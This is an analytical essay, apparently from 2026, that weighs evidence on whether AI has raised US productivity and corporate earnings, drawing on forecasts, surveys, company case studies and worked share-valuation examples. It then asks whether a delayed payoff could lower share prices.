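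An Economist article from the same period, republished in The Nightly as *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, accepted that output per worker had risen but called the evidence that AI was responsible "thin". Brynjolfsson's evidence for that link was a fall of about 16% in hiring for junior roles in sectors exposed to AI. This is indirect at best, since companies can stop hiring juniors for many reasons. He also cautioned that confirming a trend would take several more periods of sustained growth. Productivity then grew at annual rates of 0.8% and 1.4% in the first two quarters of 2026.

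### Forecasts

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ enormously. *The Impact of AI on US Productivity* (Bloom, 2026) lists MIT economist Daron Acemoglu at the low end, with 0.5% of extra growth in total over a decade, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei at the high end, with growth of 10–20% a year. DeLong puts Acemoglu's estimate at about 1% of GDP, probably because GDP includes the effect of extra investment and total factor productivity (TFP), which Bloom's figure measures, does not. *AI is everywhere except in the data* (Ma, 2026) reports a lower figure from Amodei, 5–10%.

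Most economists' forecasts are far closer to Acemoglu's. Ma reported forecasts from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania. Slok listed others by Baily, Filippucci and Bergeaud in *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026), the Apollo table that accompanied his February note.

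| Forecast | Extra productivity growth per year | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | about 0.05 points | 0.5% over 10 years |
| CBO | 0.1 points | 1% of output by 2036 |
| Penn Wharton | 0.1–0.2 points | 1.5% by 2035 |
| Filippucci and colleagues | 0.2–0.5 points | 3–8% over 15–20 years |
| Bergeaud | 0.3–0.6 points | 6–12% over 10–20 years |
| Baily and colleagues | 0.5 points at the peak | 5–10% over 10–15 years |

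Acemoglu's estimate is low because it is the product of two small numbers. He estimated that companies could profitably automate about 5% of tasks in the economy with the AI of the time. If AI cuts the cost of those tasks by 10–15%, the whole economy saves 0.5–0.75%. The result depends almost entirely on the 5%. That share should be higher now because AI systems can do much more than when he made the estimate, although companies may be slow to hand over tasks that AI can already do.

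Joachim Klement, an investment strategist, also expects only about 0.1% a year, but thinks someone may find a far more valuable use for AI in five, ten or twenty years (Klement, 2026, in *From AI productivity to lower debt?*). Messer expects AI to show up in the productivity data within five to eight years, compared with fifteen for computers.

Almost none of these forecasts would be visible in the data yet. Year-on-year productivity growth in the business sector varied between 2.0% and 3.0% from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2026, so an AI effect of 0.1 or even 0.5 points would be hard to detect. When Slok wrote that there were "no signs" of AI, he had good evidence that growth had not reached anything like Amodei's numbers, but very little evidence against the forecasts in his own table.

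### What executives tell investors

The St. Louis Fed looked for AI's effects in earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors. As Lichtenberg reported in July, Serdar Ozkan, Aakash Kalyani and Nicholas Sullivan collected about 490,000 transcripts from 5,198 US companies between 2000 and 2025 and had an AI model tag the sentences about productivity and about AI. By the end of 2025, AI featured in roughly 15% of what executives said about productivity, up from almost nothing before ChatGPT. But about 95% of those statements described gains that the executives still expected, and this share had not fallen since 2023.

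That supports Slok more strongly than the national figures do. Executives have a strong incentive to tell investors about gains they have already made, so if many companies had such gains, the share of statements about the future should have dropped by now. The optimism does seem sincere, since companies that spoke well of AI also increased their investment and research spending, a link the researchers had not found in 2024. Kalyani said that technologies typically take 20 to 30 years to spread, and that a lag of three to five years for AI "would be a huge change".

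By contrast, earlier St. Louis Fed research estimated that generative AI had raised productivity by 1.1% between 2022 and late 2024. Lichtenberg called this modest next to overall productivity growth of 1.6% in 2023 and 2.3% in 2024, but it would be more than a quarter of the total. It also works out to about half a point a year, which is near the top of the academic forecasts. The estimate is based on a survey of how many people used AI and how much time they said it saved them. If people spend the saved time on something other than producing more, the gain won't show up in GDP.

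Lichtenberg says the abundance that may keep AI's gains out of profits also cancels them out in the productivity statistics, but this should not happen for goods with a market price. Suppose AI halves the price of a marketing video and the hours needed to make it, and companies buy as many as before. Spending on videos halves, but statisticians adjust for the lower price, so real output is unchanged and output per hour doubles. The gain disappears only if statisticians miss the price drop or if the output isn't sold, as when an employee makes the video in-house and the company's sales stay the same.

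Economists at the Fed also disagree with Syverson about the aggregate data. Ozkan said there was no meaningful bump in productivity after accounting for capital investment. Syverson wrote that the faster growth since 2022 appears in TFP as well as in output per hour. They may be using different starting points or different TFP series. If Ozkan is right, more equipment explains the acceleration, and little of it came from AI making its users more efficient.

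### The latest figures

US nonfarm business productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, and manufacturing productivity at only 0.3%, according to the official November 5 estimate reported in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Nonfarm output per hour was up 2.1% from a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That year-over-year growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years.

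Both numbers may still change. The Bureau must already have revised some earlier quarters upward, because the growth rates it had published by August, combined with the new 3.6%, come to only 1.8% over the year. The November figures also use the first estimate of third-quarter GDP growth, 3.4%, which the government raised to 4.3% on November 25. If all the additional output came from nonfarm businesses and hours stayed the same, productivity would be up about 2.4% from a year earlier.

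Productivity growth of 2.1% equals the US average since 1947, so it can be explained without AI. It looks good mainly because growth from 2007 to 2019 was only 1.5%. But the pickup of 0.6 points is at least as large as every forecast in the table, so AI could have contributed as much as most economists expect. If growth would otherwise have stayed at 1.5%, AI can have added at most about 0.6 points so far, apart from whatever the statistics miss.

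National data show that workers have not been getting the productivity gains. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, output per hour rose 2.2% while hourly pay, adjusted for consumer prices, fell 0.1%. Workers' share of output was 52.9%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Higher energy prices explain part of this, and part of the rise in profits. But these figures make it harder to argue that AI has produced large gains in the rest of corporate America and that those gains have gone to wages rather than margins.

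## Why returns may take years in most companies

Slok attributes the missing gains to the work companies must do before AI earns them anything. A software company can give customers a new AI feature in its next update, but a hospital, bank, utility or manufacturer first has to change how its people work. Slok expected the longest delays in "capital-intensive, heavily regulated sectors". *AI Productivity Gains Have Yet to Spread Beyond the Technology Sector*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's summary of his note, lists process redesign, data governance, compliance and old computer systems among the causes of delay.

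The best detail on that work comes from Peter Cappelli, the Wharton professor who studied Ricoh and has since looked for other companies that got AI to work.

### The work before the payoff

One of Cappelli's cases is a physician-owned health care system in Texas that wanted chatbots to schedule appointments. According to CHRO Today's *The Implementation of AI* (2026), a summary of a talk he gave in February, the health system first had to map every type of appointment and every provider's schedule, then get offices that had always run their own calendars to follow common rules. Completed appointments and billings rose 24% without any new physicians, partly because the chatbots found openings that staff routinely missed. But one patient in ten asks for a human immediately, and the chatbots must hand over any call that raises a medical concern, so the health system still needs people to answer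 its phones.

Even with a better model, the Texas offices would have had to do most of that preparation. They had to agree on rules, and some doctors presumably had to give up habits they liked.

Incompatible data can delay a company even when its own offices agree. The roughly 800 US health insurers have no common data standard, so clinics that need an insurer's approval for a treatment often have to phone for it. Some clinics now have chatbots wait on hold, and some insurers have chatbots answer. This saves staff time, but both sides are paying for AI to get around the lack of a shared format.

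At Ford, some of the information the AI tools needed was not in any database. Rogelberg reported that the company uses AI vision systems in 33 plants, where more than 1,000 cameras carry out millions of inspections. Ford hired 350 veteran engineers partly because the AI tools lacked their knowledge. Charles Poon, Ford's vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, said the company "didn't pay as much attention as we should have" to their experience. Ford's case shows a cause of delay, but the company gave no figures for the cost or the payoff, so the length of the delay is unknown.

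There is less evidence on regulation. The mandatory handover in Texas is a safety rule that limits how much labor the chatbots can save, but none of these cases measures how long companies wait for regulators. Slok may be right that rules slow regulated industries, but he hasn't shown it.

### The Ricoh case

The Ricoh unit that Cappelli studied handles mail about insurance claims. Cappelli describes employees opening envelopes, identifying the contents, sorting the documents and copying the information into the company's system. About 44 people did this. Quality was poor, staff turnover was high, and claims were increasing sharply.

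Ricoh found that a large language model could do the job well, but at three times the cost of its employees. It then built a system in which cheap AI tools do part of the work and more expensive ones handle the harder cases. A team of six, three of them outside consultants, spent about a year getting it to work. Ricoh paid about $500,000 for outside help and then $200,000 a month in AI fees. The system also needed what Cappelli estimates were millions of observations, and Ricoh has to update it whenever an insurer changes a form. Employees still deal with missing information and illegible handwriting.

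Rogelberg's July article attributed the tripled cost to the finished system. But Cappelli's January account to Fortune (2026) shows that the cost tripled in the first attempt, while productivity tripled with the later design. Fortune reported a reduction from 44 employees to 39, but Cappelli's column says headcount stayed the same.

When does such a project pay back? Ricoh's wages are not public, but Cappelli told Fortune that the AI fees were higher than the old payroll for the task. Suppose each employee cost $4,000 a month, for a payroll of $176,000. The new system then costs $356,000 a month, $200,000 for AI and $156,000 for the remaining 39 employees. Whether that saves money depends on how many documents arrive:

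| Documents, compared with before | Monthly cost by hand | Monthly cost with AI | Monthly saving | Time to recover $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same number | $176,000 | $356,000 | −$180,000 | never |
| 2 times | $352,000 | $356,000 | −$4,000 | never |
| 2.5 times | $440,000 | $356,000 | $84,000 | 6 months |
| 3 times | $528,000 | $356,000 | $172,000 | 3 months |

Eliminating the five jobs saves only $20,000 a month. At the old volume, the system would lose money even if the AI fees were much lower because there were fewer documents. On these assumptions, it saves money only because Ricoh had far more work coming than its staff could handle. At triple the volume, output per employee is 3.4 times as high, but the cost per document falls by only a third because the AI fees offset much of the labor savings.

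Ashok Shenoy, a vice president of Ricoh USA, told Fortune that the project broke even in less than a year, cut total costs by an estimated 15% and was cheaper than the previous "operating model". This seems to contradict Cappelli, but an operating model can include more than wages, and Shenoy may have been comparing the new system with the cost of handling a larger volume by hand. In the example above, the saving would be 15% at about 2.4 times the old volume. Ricoh would then save about $63,000 a month and recover the $500,000 in eight months, which fits Shenoy's claim. Counting the year of development, it would recover the money about 20 months after the project began, or later if the pay of its own staff on the team is included.

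Ricoh's twenty-month result depends on well-paid work and growing demand, conditions that many companies don't have. If each employee had cost $2,000 a month, the system would lose money even at triple the volume, and Cappelli draws the same conclusion about low-paid jobs in general. A single claims processor can triple its volume by winning customers from its rivals, but the whole industry can't unless people file three times as many claims. For the industry, savings would have to come mainly from employing fewer people, which Ricoh barely did.

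Cappelli's other cases follow a similar pattern. Accenture, a consulting firm, found him companies that had introduced AI, and he later met with 30 companies to discuss their efforts. *4 surprising finds about how AI is—and isn’t—actually working* concludes that off-the-shelf AI was not enough at any of the companies, that management was a bigger problem than technology, and that headcount did not fall. Most of the successes used older machine learning, which makes predictions from a company's own data, rather than language models. Cappelli still expects AI to pay off in the long run. Since Accenture picked companies that had succeeded, the typical company probably takes longer to see returns. CHRO Today reported that some projects need decades to pay back.

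### What companies and workers report

Four surveys have shaped the debate about how much companies gain from AI. The most quoted number comes from the weakest of them.

That number is the 5% from a 2025 report by MIT's NANDA initiative, a research project on AI agents. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders and reviewed about 300 public AI projects. They counted a custom-built AI tool as a success if users or executives reported a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. About 60% of organizations had considered such tools, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had put one into regular use. By these figures, about a quarter of the organizations that ran a pilot succeeded. The popular claim that 95% of pilots fail is wrong because the 5% is a share of all organizations, including those that never ran a pilot.

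Critics also objected that the sample was small and not random, that the researchers relied more on interviewees' impressions than on financial accounts, and that they allowed only about six months for a return to appear. Ricoh would have counted as a failure by that standard during its year of development. The report is reasonable evidence that custom AI projects were hard to finish in early 2025, but weak evidence of how many companies will eventually profit.

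In February 2026, the National Bureau of Economic Research published a much larger survey of about 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nearly 90% of firms reported no effect of AI on employment or productivity over the previous three years (Rogelberg, 2026, *Thousands of CEOs admit AI had no impact on employment or productivity*). About two thirds of the executives used AI themselves, but only for about 1.5 hours a week. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

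Those three years began before most companies had any generative AI, and an executive could easily miss a gain of 1%. The forecast is more useful for testing Slok's argument. It is a little under half a percentage point a year, similar to the more optimistic academic estimates. If share prices are based on profits jumping almost at once, investors expect much more than the executives running these companies do.

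*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June. In the survey, 37% credited AI with at least some contribution to their organization's operating profit, about the same as in 2025. Only about 6% attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and called its effect significant, and that share was also flat. Over the same year, the share of AI-using organizations that were scaling it across the company rose from 38% to 44%.

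These are opinions rather than audited results, and the 37% includes companies with a tiny gain. But many respondents were executives, who have little reason to play down their own company's success. Nearly two thirds did not report any effect on profit, which supports Slok fairly well.

The answers about individual departments suggest why. In supply chain management, 41% of respondents whose companies used AI there reported lower costs, but most of them put the reduction at 10% or less. If a department accounts for 5% of a company's costs, a 10% saving there lowers the total by half a percent, which few people would notice in the annual results. The survey also suggests that companies expect changes too soon. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but only about half that share now report that it did.

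Employees describe much bigger effects on their own work. In McKinsey's survey, 80% said AI had made them more productive. Boston Consulting Group (BCG) surveyed 11,749 people for *AI at Work* (2026). About a third were frontline employees, BCG's term for white-collar workers who do not manage anyone, though Fortune described everyone surveyed that way. Of the frontline employees, 74% used AI at least several times a week, up from 51% in 2025, and 42% of those regular users said they saved at least a full workday per week.

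If that were accurate, about 31% of frontline office workers would be saving at least a fifth of their time. That would be at least 6% of all the hours this group works. A gain that large should be visible in companies' results if employees used the time to produce more. Some probably overestimate their savings, and much of the time they do save seems to go to other things. With little guidance from their employers, more than half of the frontline users did not put the saved time into strategic work. BCG (2026) wrote that without a wider transformation, such time "leaks out of the organization".

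An experiment that the economist Raffaella Sadun described in a presentation shows one way this happens. Researchers randomly gave employees at 66 firms access to Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Time spent writing email fell by 31%, but time in meetings did not change. Employees can write email faster on their own, but they need their colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting. Random assignment makes the experiment better evidence than the surveys, but the experiment tested only an assistant, not a redesigned company.

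BCG's comparison between companies also links redesign to better results. Among respondents whose employers had only handed out AI tools, 43% saw a measurable business improvement, compared with 67% where employers had also redesigned processes or built new products around AI. This doesn't prove that redesign causes the improvement, since well-run companies may be better at both redesigning work and getting results, and BCG earns money by advising on redesign. Accenture, which has the same commercial interest, similarly found that companies are adopting AI faster than they change their processes and often leave old IT systems in place, according to ITPro.

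Jim Reid, the global head of macro and thematic research at the Deutsche Bank Research Institute, expressed much the same view as Slok in the week the note made news. He told Bloomberg Television on July 7 that embedding AI properly in companies would take "a number of years" (Rogelberg, 2026, *AI’s productivity gains are years away*). He also said that nothing else in his career had shown comparable potential for productivity. Like Slok, he gave no date and did not explain how he arrived at "years". His agreement shows that someone outside Apollo shared the view, but it adds no evidence about timing.

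### The case for a shorter delay

Most of this evidence describes AI that companies bought in 2024 and 2025. AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of steps on their own, have since become much more capable. They now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Large companies have responded quickly. Tinkoff and colleagues found that among organizations with at least $1 billion in revenue, which include most S&P 500 companies, the share scaling agents in at least one business function rose from 27% to 40% in a year. The share at smaller organizations stayed at 22%. In BCG's survey, the share of regular AI users whose employers had built agents into workflows rose from 13% to 30%.

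Adoption still differs between sectors roughly as Slok expected. In McKinsey's survey, 31% of respondents at technology companies reported scaling agents in software engineering. In industries outside technology, media and telecommunications, no more than 17% reported scaling agents in any one function. The Census Bureau found a similar gap among US firms. About 10% used generative AI to produce goods or services at the end of 2025, and the rate was at least three times higher in industries that produce information and communications technology, according to IESE, a business school.

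Ricoh provides the best evidence that the delay shrinks with practice. *How Ricoh built a scalable intelligent document processing solution on AWS* (2026), by Ricoh employees Jacobson and Fulek, describes a reusable system the company built for later customers. The system cut the time to set up a new customer from weeks to days and the engineering hours per deployment by more than 90%. The post is partly advertising for Amazon's cloud service, and its capacity figures are projections. But it is plausible that later deployments go faster, because much of what Ricoh learned about documents in its first year would apply to the next customer.

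How long the whole economy takes to convert depends heavily on how much companies can reuse from one process in the next. A company that has ten processes to convert, can handle only one at a time and needs a year for each will finish in ten years. If every process after the first takes a tenth as long, it will finish in just under two. The real figure is probably in between, since a company can reuse software for sorting documents in another document process, but not for scheduling surgery or running a power plant.

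Other reported gains are smaller or come from the sector where Slok already expected them. Productivity among engineers at Yahoo, which Apollo's funds own, rose by more than 20%, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Building AI Capabilities Into Portfolio Companies at Apollo*. AI assistants in Yahoo's other departments saved each user about an hour per week, or 2.5% of a 40-hour week. Apollo, Slok's employer, is also betting that adoption can be sped up in the industries he calls slow. It is a founding backer of a firm that will build Anthropic's Claude models into the operations of midsize health care and manufacturing companies, according to *Apollo Backs New AI Services Firm, Targets $751 Billion Hyperscaler Capex*.

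### Which obstacles better models remove

Better models help with some of the work. They can read worse handwriting and cope with unfamiliar forms, so a company starting on Ricoh's project today should need fewer examples and leave fewer exceptions for its staff to handle. They also make it easier to connect AI to old software. Nearly a third of McKinsey's respondents said their organization had decided against buying at least one software product because it could build the functions itself with coding agents. In health care, which Slok put first on his list of slow sectors, the share was 39%, second to technology, though only 47 people from the sector answered.

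AI can sometimes make reorganization unnecessary, as when the clinics' chatbots phone insurers that have no common data format. In the most optimistic case, agents could adapt to any company as it is, just as a new employee can learn a badly organized company's odd procedures and be useful within weeks. That would avoid much of the delay Slok describes. Shenoy expected agents to partly or fully automate some of Ricoh's workflows within six to twelve months of January 2026, but with a person still resolving unclear cases.

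Even when an agent can do the work, companies have to settle who is responsible for its mistakes, which patient records it may read and whether a regulator will accept its decisions. Half of the respondents to a question in BCG's survey said their company had no clear guidance on managing teams of people and AI. More reliable agents should make these questions easier to settle, but managers and regulators will first want to see a track record, which takes time to build. Companies also need the cooperation of employees, who know how the work is really done. Cappelli warned that employees can "quiet quit" a chatbot they don't want.

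Costs can slow adoption too. About 20% of McKinsey's respondents said operating costs, including spending on tokens, had limited their use of AI, although most planned to invest more.

On this evidence, "five months" was never realistic for a hospital or a bank. Five years looks too long for document handling, customer service and software development, where companies can copy what worked elsewhere. Five years is more plausible for work that involves physical equipment, patient safety or many independent organizations. It is also more plausible for company-wide profits, which depend on many projects succeeding.

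In an interview recorded on July 15, Slok's colleague Bittencourt (2026), who leads Apollo's thematic investing team, said companies were starting to move from experiments to full deployment, and that agents had "really exploded" earlier in the year. To look for signs that adoption is speeding up, his team tracks about 200 software and business services companies, whose customers might replace them with AI. If AI were spreading as fast as investors expect, these companies' earnings should be among the first to suffer. Analysts expected AI-related declines at only about ten of them over the next couple of years, but investors had already cut what they would pay for each dollar of earnings in parts of both industries.

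## How a delayed payoff lowers share prices

*2026 Mid-Year Outlook*, a report from the financial data company LSEG (Dhillon, Glow and colleagues, 2026), reports that software shares were about 30% below their recent peak in mid-2026, even though analysts had barely changed their earnings forecasts. Investors feared that AI would eventually take these companies' customers. The repricing that Slok warned about would work the same way, except that investors would fear AI paying off too late.

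### What a share is worth

A share entitles its owner to part of the cash that a company will pay out over its lifetime. Cash that arrives later is worth less today, because investors could have earned a return on the money in the meantime and because it might never arrive. If they want 9% a year, $100 due in one year is worth $91.74 today, and $100 due in six years is worth $59.63. The 9% is called the discount rate. A company's value is the sum of all its future payments, each discounted in this way:

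value = C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + C₃/(1 + r)³ + …

C₁ is next year's cash, C₂ the cash of the year after, and r the discount rate. If the cash grows at a constant rate g forever, and g is smaller than r, the sum simplifies to:

value = C₁ / (r − g)

Small changes in r or g can make a large difference, because the formula divides by the gap between them.

Slok's illustrative chart shows two diverging earnings paths but no cash flows or discount rate. Rogelberg equated the higher path, expected earnings, with current market pricing. But if actual earnings are 30% below expectations in one year, the share price is not necessarily 30% too high, because it also depends on every other year.

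This example uses invented numbers, not Slok's, to show the scale of the effect. A company generates 10 a year in cash for its shareholders, who use a discount rate of 9%, expect growth of 3% a year and believe that AI will double the cash to 20 at once. The company is then worth 20 / (0.09 − 0.03), or 333. If the cash instead stays at 10 for five years and then jumps to 23.2, the level it would have reached by then had it doubled at once, the company is worth 290. The first five payments account for 39 of that and the later ones for 251.

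| What happens to the cash | Discount rate | Value | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles at once | 9% | 333 | |
| Doubles at once | 10% | 286 | −14% |
| Stays at 10 for five years, then catches up | 9% | 290 | −13% |
| Stays at 10 for five years, then catches up | 10% | 244 | −27% |
| Stays at 10 for five years, then starts from 20 | 9% | 256 | −23% |
| Never doubles, grows 3% a year from 10 | 9% | 167 | −50% |

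A five-year delay by itself lowers the price by 13% if the company later makes up the lost growth, and by 23% if it never does. Slok's chart, in which the gap keeps widening, is closer to the second case. Either fall would hurt investors without being a crash. The price would fall further only if investors also doubted the size of the payoff, demanded a higher return, or were forced to sell.

A delay would probably cause some of that doubt, because after several years without gains, investors could reasonably conclude that the gains may never come. If they expect the five-year delay with catch-up but see a one-in-four chance that the cash never doubles, the company is worth 259, or 22% less.

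The discount rate can also rise. It is the interest rate on safe government bonds plus the equity risk premium, the extra return investors want for holding shares. Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, gives the example of a crisis in which the premium surges from 4% to 6%. That increase would raise the discount rate in the earlier example from 9% to 11% and cut the value from 333 to 250, even if the cash doubled on time. MSCI (2026), a company that compiles share indexes, wrote that the premium was at a low last seen in the dot-com era, which made shares "more vulnerable to a correction".

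A lower risk premium could raise share prices more than higher profits would, according to estimates by the investment research firm 22V Research. The firm calculated that if AI savings raised the S&P 500's profit margin from 15.2% to 15.9%, higher earnings and payouts would add about 5% to the index's fair value, and a lower risk premium would add another 10% to 50%. The second figure is uncertain, as the wide range shows. Investors who accept a lower premium because of AI can also change their minds long before the savings appear in company accounts.

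Investors who bought shares with borrowed money may have to sell when prices drop, whatever they think the company is worth. This forced selling can push the price below the share's discounted value for a while, and the formula does not account for it.

### Did prices assume a fast payoff?

Investors can't be shown to expect money soon just because a share price is high. A company whose cash starts at 10 and grows by 6% a year is also worth 333, since 10 / (0.09 − 0.06) is 333. For the next 24 years, it would generate less cash than the company in the example. No large company can keep growing at 6% forever, but a few decades of fast growth would have a similar effect. Slok's claim that markets expect "instant earnings growth" therefore needs evidence from forecasts, not just from high valuations.

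Slok's own earlier note, Apollo's *No Impact of AI Expected for Corporate Earnings Outside Tech*, published on February 10, 2026, seems to contradict this. He found that analysts had significantly raised their forecasts for the Magnificent Seven since President Trump's "Liberation Day" tariff announcement of April 2, 2025, but had left those for the S&P 493 basically unchanged. He concluded that the consensus "does not expect AI to improve profitability" outside the tech sector. In June, he wrote that the value of AI companies depends entirely on S&P 493 margins rising. This leaves unclear why investors were paying so much for AI suppliers if analysts didn't expect the customers to gain.

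Part of the answer is that the two notes cover different periods. The chart behind the February note, Apollo's *Investors do not believe AI will result in higher earnings*, shows only forecasts of 2026 earnings. In the example above, the first year's cash makes up 5.5% of the company's value, and the first five years' cash makes up about a quarter. Investors could expect large gains at the S&P 493 in 2030 without any analyst changing a forecast for 2026.

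The February evidence was also weaker than Slok's conclusion. Although their forecasts were unchanged, analysts still expected the S&P 493's earnings to rise 11.8% in 2026, according to FactSet. Analysts also tend to lower their estimates, by an average of 2.0% during a quarter over the past five years, as Butters reported in July, so an unchanged forecast was slightly better than usual. Tariffs might also have hidden some optimism about AI.

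Chip makers get paid before AI's final customers, such as hospitals and banks, gain anything from it. Nvidia and Micron sell to hyperscalers, and analysts estimate hyperscalers' capital spending at about $800 billion for 2026, according to Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026). Analysts can therefore forecast a jump in the suppliers' profits and no AI gain for hospitals and banks in the same year without contradicting themselves.

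They can't do so for long, because the hyperscalers have to earn the money back. *Monitoring the AI Trade* (Slok, Shah and Galwankar, July 2026) shows that analysts expect the hyperscalers' free cash flow (the cash left after capital spending) to surge by 2028. That forecast is the best indication of the timetable behind these share prices, and its horizon of about two years falls between Slok's five months and his five years. For the forecast to hold, other companies would have to pay much more for AI by 2028. Their margins would fall unless AI saved them at least as much as the increase or brought in enough new revenue.

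Together, the two notes imply that investors in AI suppliers were counting on revenue from customers whose forecasts did not yet include a matching gain. Some of that revenue could come from customers outside the index, or from companies that pass their savings on in lower prices. Otherwise, either the forecasts for the suppliers were too high or those for the customers were too low. The suppliers' shareholders had more to lose, because the share prices of customers such as banks did not include a gain from AI.

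Analysts became more optimistic about the S&P 493 after February. Their forecast for its 2026 earnings growth rose from 14.7% at the end of March to 17.9% in May, according to FactSet. The July charts of Slok and colleagues show 20% for 2026 and 15% for 2027. "Basically unchanged" was out of date by the time of the June note. But the higher forecasts did not necessarily reflect optimism about companies that use AI. Butters (2026), in *Are “Magnificent 7” Companies Still Top Contributors to S&P 500 Earnings Growth*, found that chip makers and oil companies led the expected second-quarter growth outside the Magnificent 7. They later led the actual growth too.

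In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) inferred expectations from spending instead of share prices. Capital spending at five large companies grew from $155 billion in 2022 to a forecast $755 billion in 2026. In their model, spending on that scale makes sense if a boom would multiply productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. Some of their scenarios assume that such a boom is more likely in 2028 and 2029, but the spending data don't establish those dates. The result is evidence that managers expect a very large payoff, but much weaker evidence that they expect it soon.

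### How expensive AI shares were in mid-2026

Investors usually judge a share price by the price-to-earnings ratio, the price divided by a year's earnings per share. The forward ratio uses analysts' earnings forecasts for the next 12 months, and the trailing ratio uses earnings from the past 12 months. If cash is counted as earnings, the company in the example would have a trailing ratio of 33 and a forward ratio of 17, because its price already reflects the doubling.

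The S&P 500 looked like a milder version of this. On July 10, Butters put its forward ratio at 20.5 and its trailing ratio at 28.0, compared with ten-year averages of 19.0 and 23.4. These figures imply that analysts expected earnings over the next 12 months to be 37% higher than over the past 12, while the ten-year averages imply a gap of about 23%. If earnings had stayed flat and investors had still paid 20.5 times earnings, the index would have fallen by 27%.

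This supports Slok's view that prices depended on fast growth. But the forecast covers growth from all causes, including oil prices, so it is weak evidence of how quickly companies would benefit from using AI.

By the same measure, AI shares were not unusually expensive. Fortune (2026) reported that the Magnificent Seven traded at 29 times forward earnings in January, well below the ratios in the 40s they had reached earlier in the decade. The ratio had probably fallen further by the summer. A fund that holds the seven was down 6.6% for the year in late June, according to Yardeni QuickTakes, while analysts had raised their earnings forecasts. Morningstar's *4 Charts on the Not-so-Magnificent Seven* (2026) partly attributed Microsoft's weak year to investors' fears that its data centers would not earn enough.

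Butters found the highest forward ratios in consumer discretionary, at 25.9, and industrials, at 25.5. Both were above the technology sector's ratio, even though technology share prices had risen 30.9% since the end of March. The comparison is a little misleading because consumer discretionary includes Amazon and Tesla.

Measures that don't rely on forecasts looked much worse. The cyclically adjusted price-to-earnings ratio, or CAPE, divides the price by average inflation-adjusted earnings over the past ten years. The *Shiller Quarterly Market Forecast* (2026) put it at 36.5 for the United States in the second quarter and estimated a return of only 3.2% a year over the next decade, before inflation. July charts by Slok and colleagues showed the CAPE near its all-time high and the S&P 500's price-to-sales ratio at a record. A high price-to-sales ratio is easier to justify when profit margins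 are also at a record, but it leaves investors exposed if margins return to normal.

Goldman Sachs analysts Dominic Wilson and Vickie Chang estimated the present value of the extra income that AI could bring US companies. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported their baseline as $8 trillion, with a plausible range of $5 trillion to $19 trillion. By July 2026, the baseline had risen to about $9 trillion, according to Goldman Sachs' *Are US Stock Market Valuations Outpacing Fundamentals?* (2026). But by then AI-related companies had gained roughly $27 trillion in market value since November 2022, up from a gain of $19 trillion seven months earlier.

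The companies have other businesses, so AI does not account for the full $27 trillion. Wilson and Chang thought that optimistic assumptions could close the gap, most plausibly if AI companies keep an unusually large share of the gains. Even so, the market value had grown by $8 trillion while the estimate of what could justify it had grown by $1 trillion. This comparison is a better reason for concern than Slok's illustrative chart because it uses an actual estimate of the payoff.

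### The case that earnings justified the prices

Dhillon and colleagues reported that analysts had raised their forecast of the S&P 500's 2027 earnings by nearly $50 per share in seven months, to a record $400. The forecast rose by over five percentage points more than the index, which lowered the forward ratio to 18.4. FactSet's ratio was higher, at 20.5, probably because it uses earnings for the next 12 months rather than for 2027. In the internet bubble of 2000, by contrast, investors were paying more and more for each dollar of expected earnings.

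Dhillon and colleagues also divided the forward ratio by the expected long-term growth rate. The result had fallen below 1 for the S&P 500 for the first time in five years, and was 0.51 for technology. They calculated that most hyperscalers' returns on recent investments exceeded their cost of capital, by 34 percentage points at Meta and 21 at Alphabet, while Oracle's fell 2 points short.

This is a good answer to the claim that prices rose on enthusiasm alone, but it is less convincing about the future. The technology figure assumes long-term earnings growth of nearly 45% a year, which would multiply earnings more than sixfold in five years. The returns at Meta and Alphabet reflect the past three years, so they provide little evidence about the data centers the companies are still building.

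Some of the earnings used to justify AI valuations also came from those valuations. In the first quarter, Alphabet and Amazon gained a combined $53 billion on their stakes in Anthropic (Dhillon (2026), in *Magnificent-7 Earnings Preview (26Q2)*). Without those gains, S&P 500 earnings would have grown 22.3% instead of 29.4%. In the second quarter, Alphabet earned $9.11 per share, but only $2.85 without its investment gains, slightly less than the $2.88 analysts had forecast (Butters (2026), in *Alphabet Drives S&P 500 Earnings Growth to Highest Level Since 2021*). When investors value Anthropic more highly, Alphabet's profit rises and its shares look cheaper relative to that profit. Forward ratios mostly avoid this problem because analysts had not forecast the gains.

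A more serious problem is that the suppliers' profits may not last. Dhillon expected Nvidia to provide nearly 65% of the Magnificent Seven's second-quarter earnings growth. Without Nvidia, the group's earnings would grow 14.8%, well below the S&P 493's 24.2%. Nvidia's profits depend on other companies continuing to build data centers. Goldman Sachs warned that investors might be overestimating how long such profits will last "beyond the next 2-3 years", and saw a growing risk of an "earnings bubble" even though the ratios looked reasonable.

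Suppose the company in the example is a chip supplier. Its cash doubles at once, as investors expected, but after three years it drops back to what it would have been without AI. The company is then worth 193, or 42% less than the 333 that investors paid. That loss is about three times the loss from a five-year delay. Slok expects companies that see no quick return to cut their AI spending, so a delay at the customers could end the suppliers' boom early and make their shares fall much further than the delay alone would justify.

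## Token prices, cash flow and who pays for the AI boom

Share prices could also fall even if AI pays off on time. Slok warned in June that every hospital and bank could succeed with AI and token prices could still drop so far that the hyperscalers earn too little.

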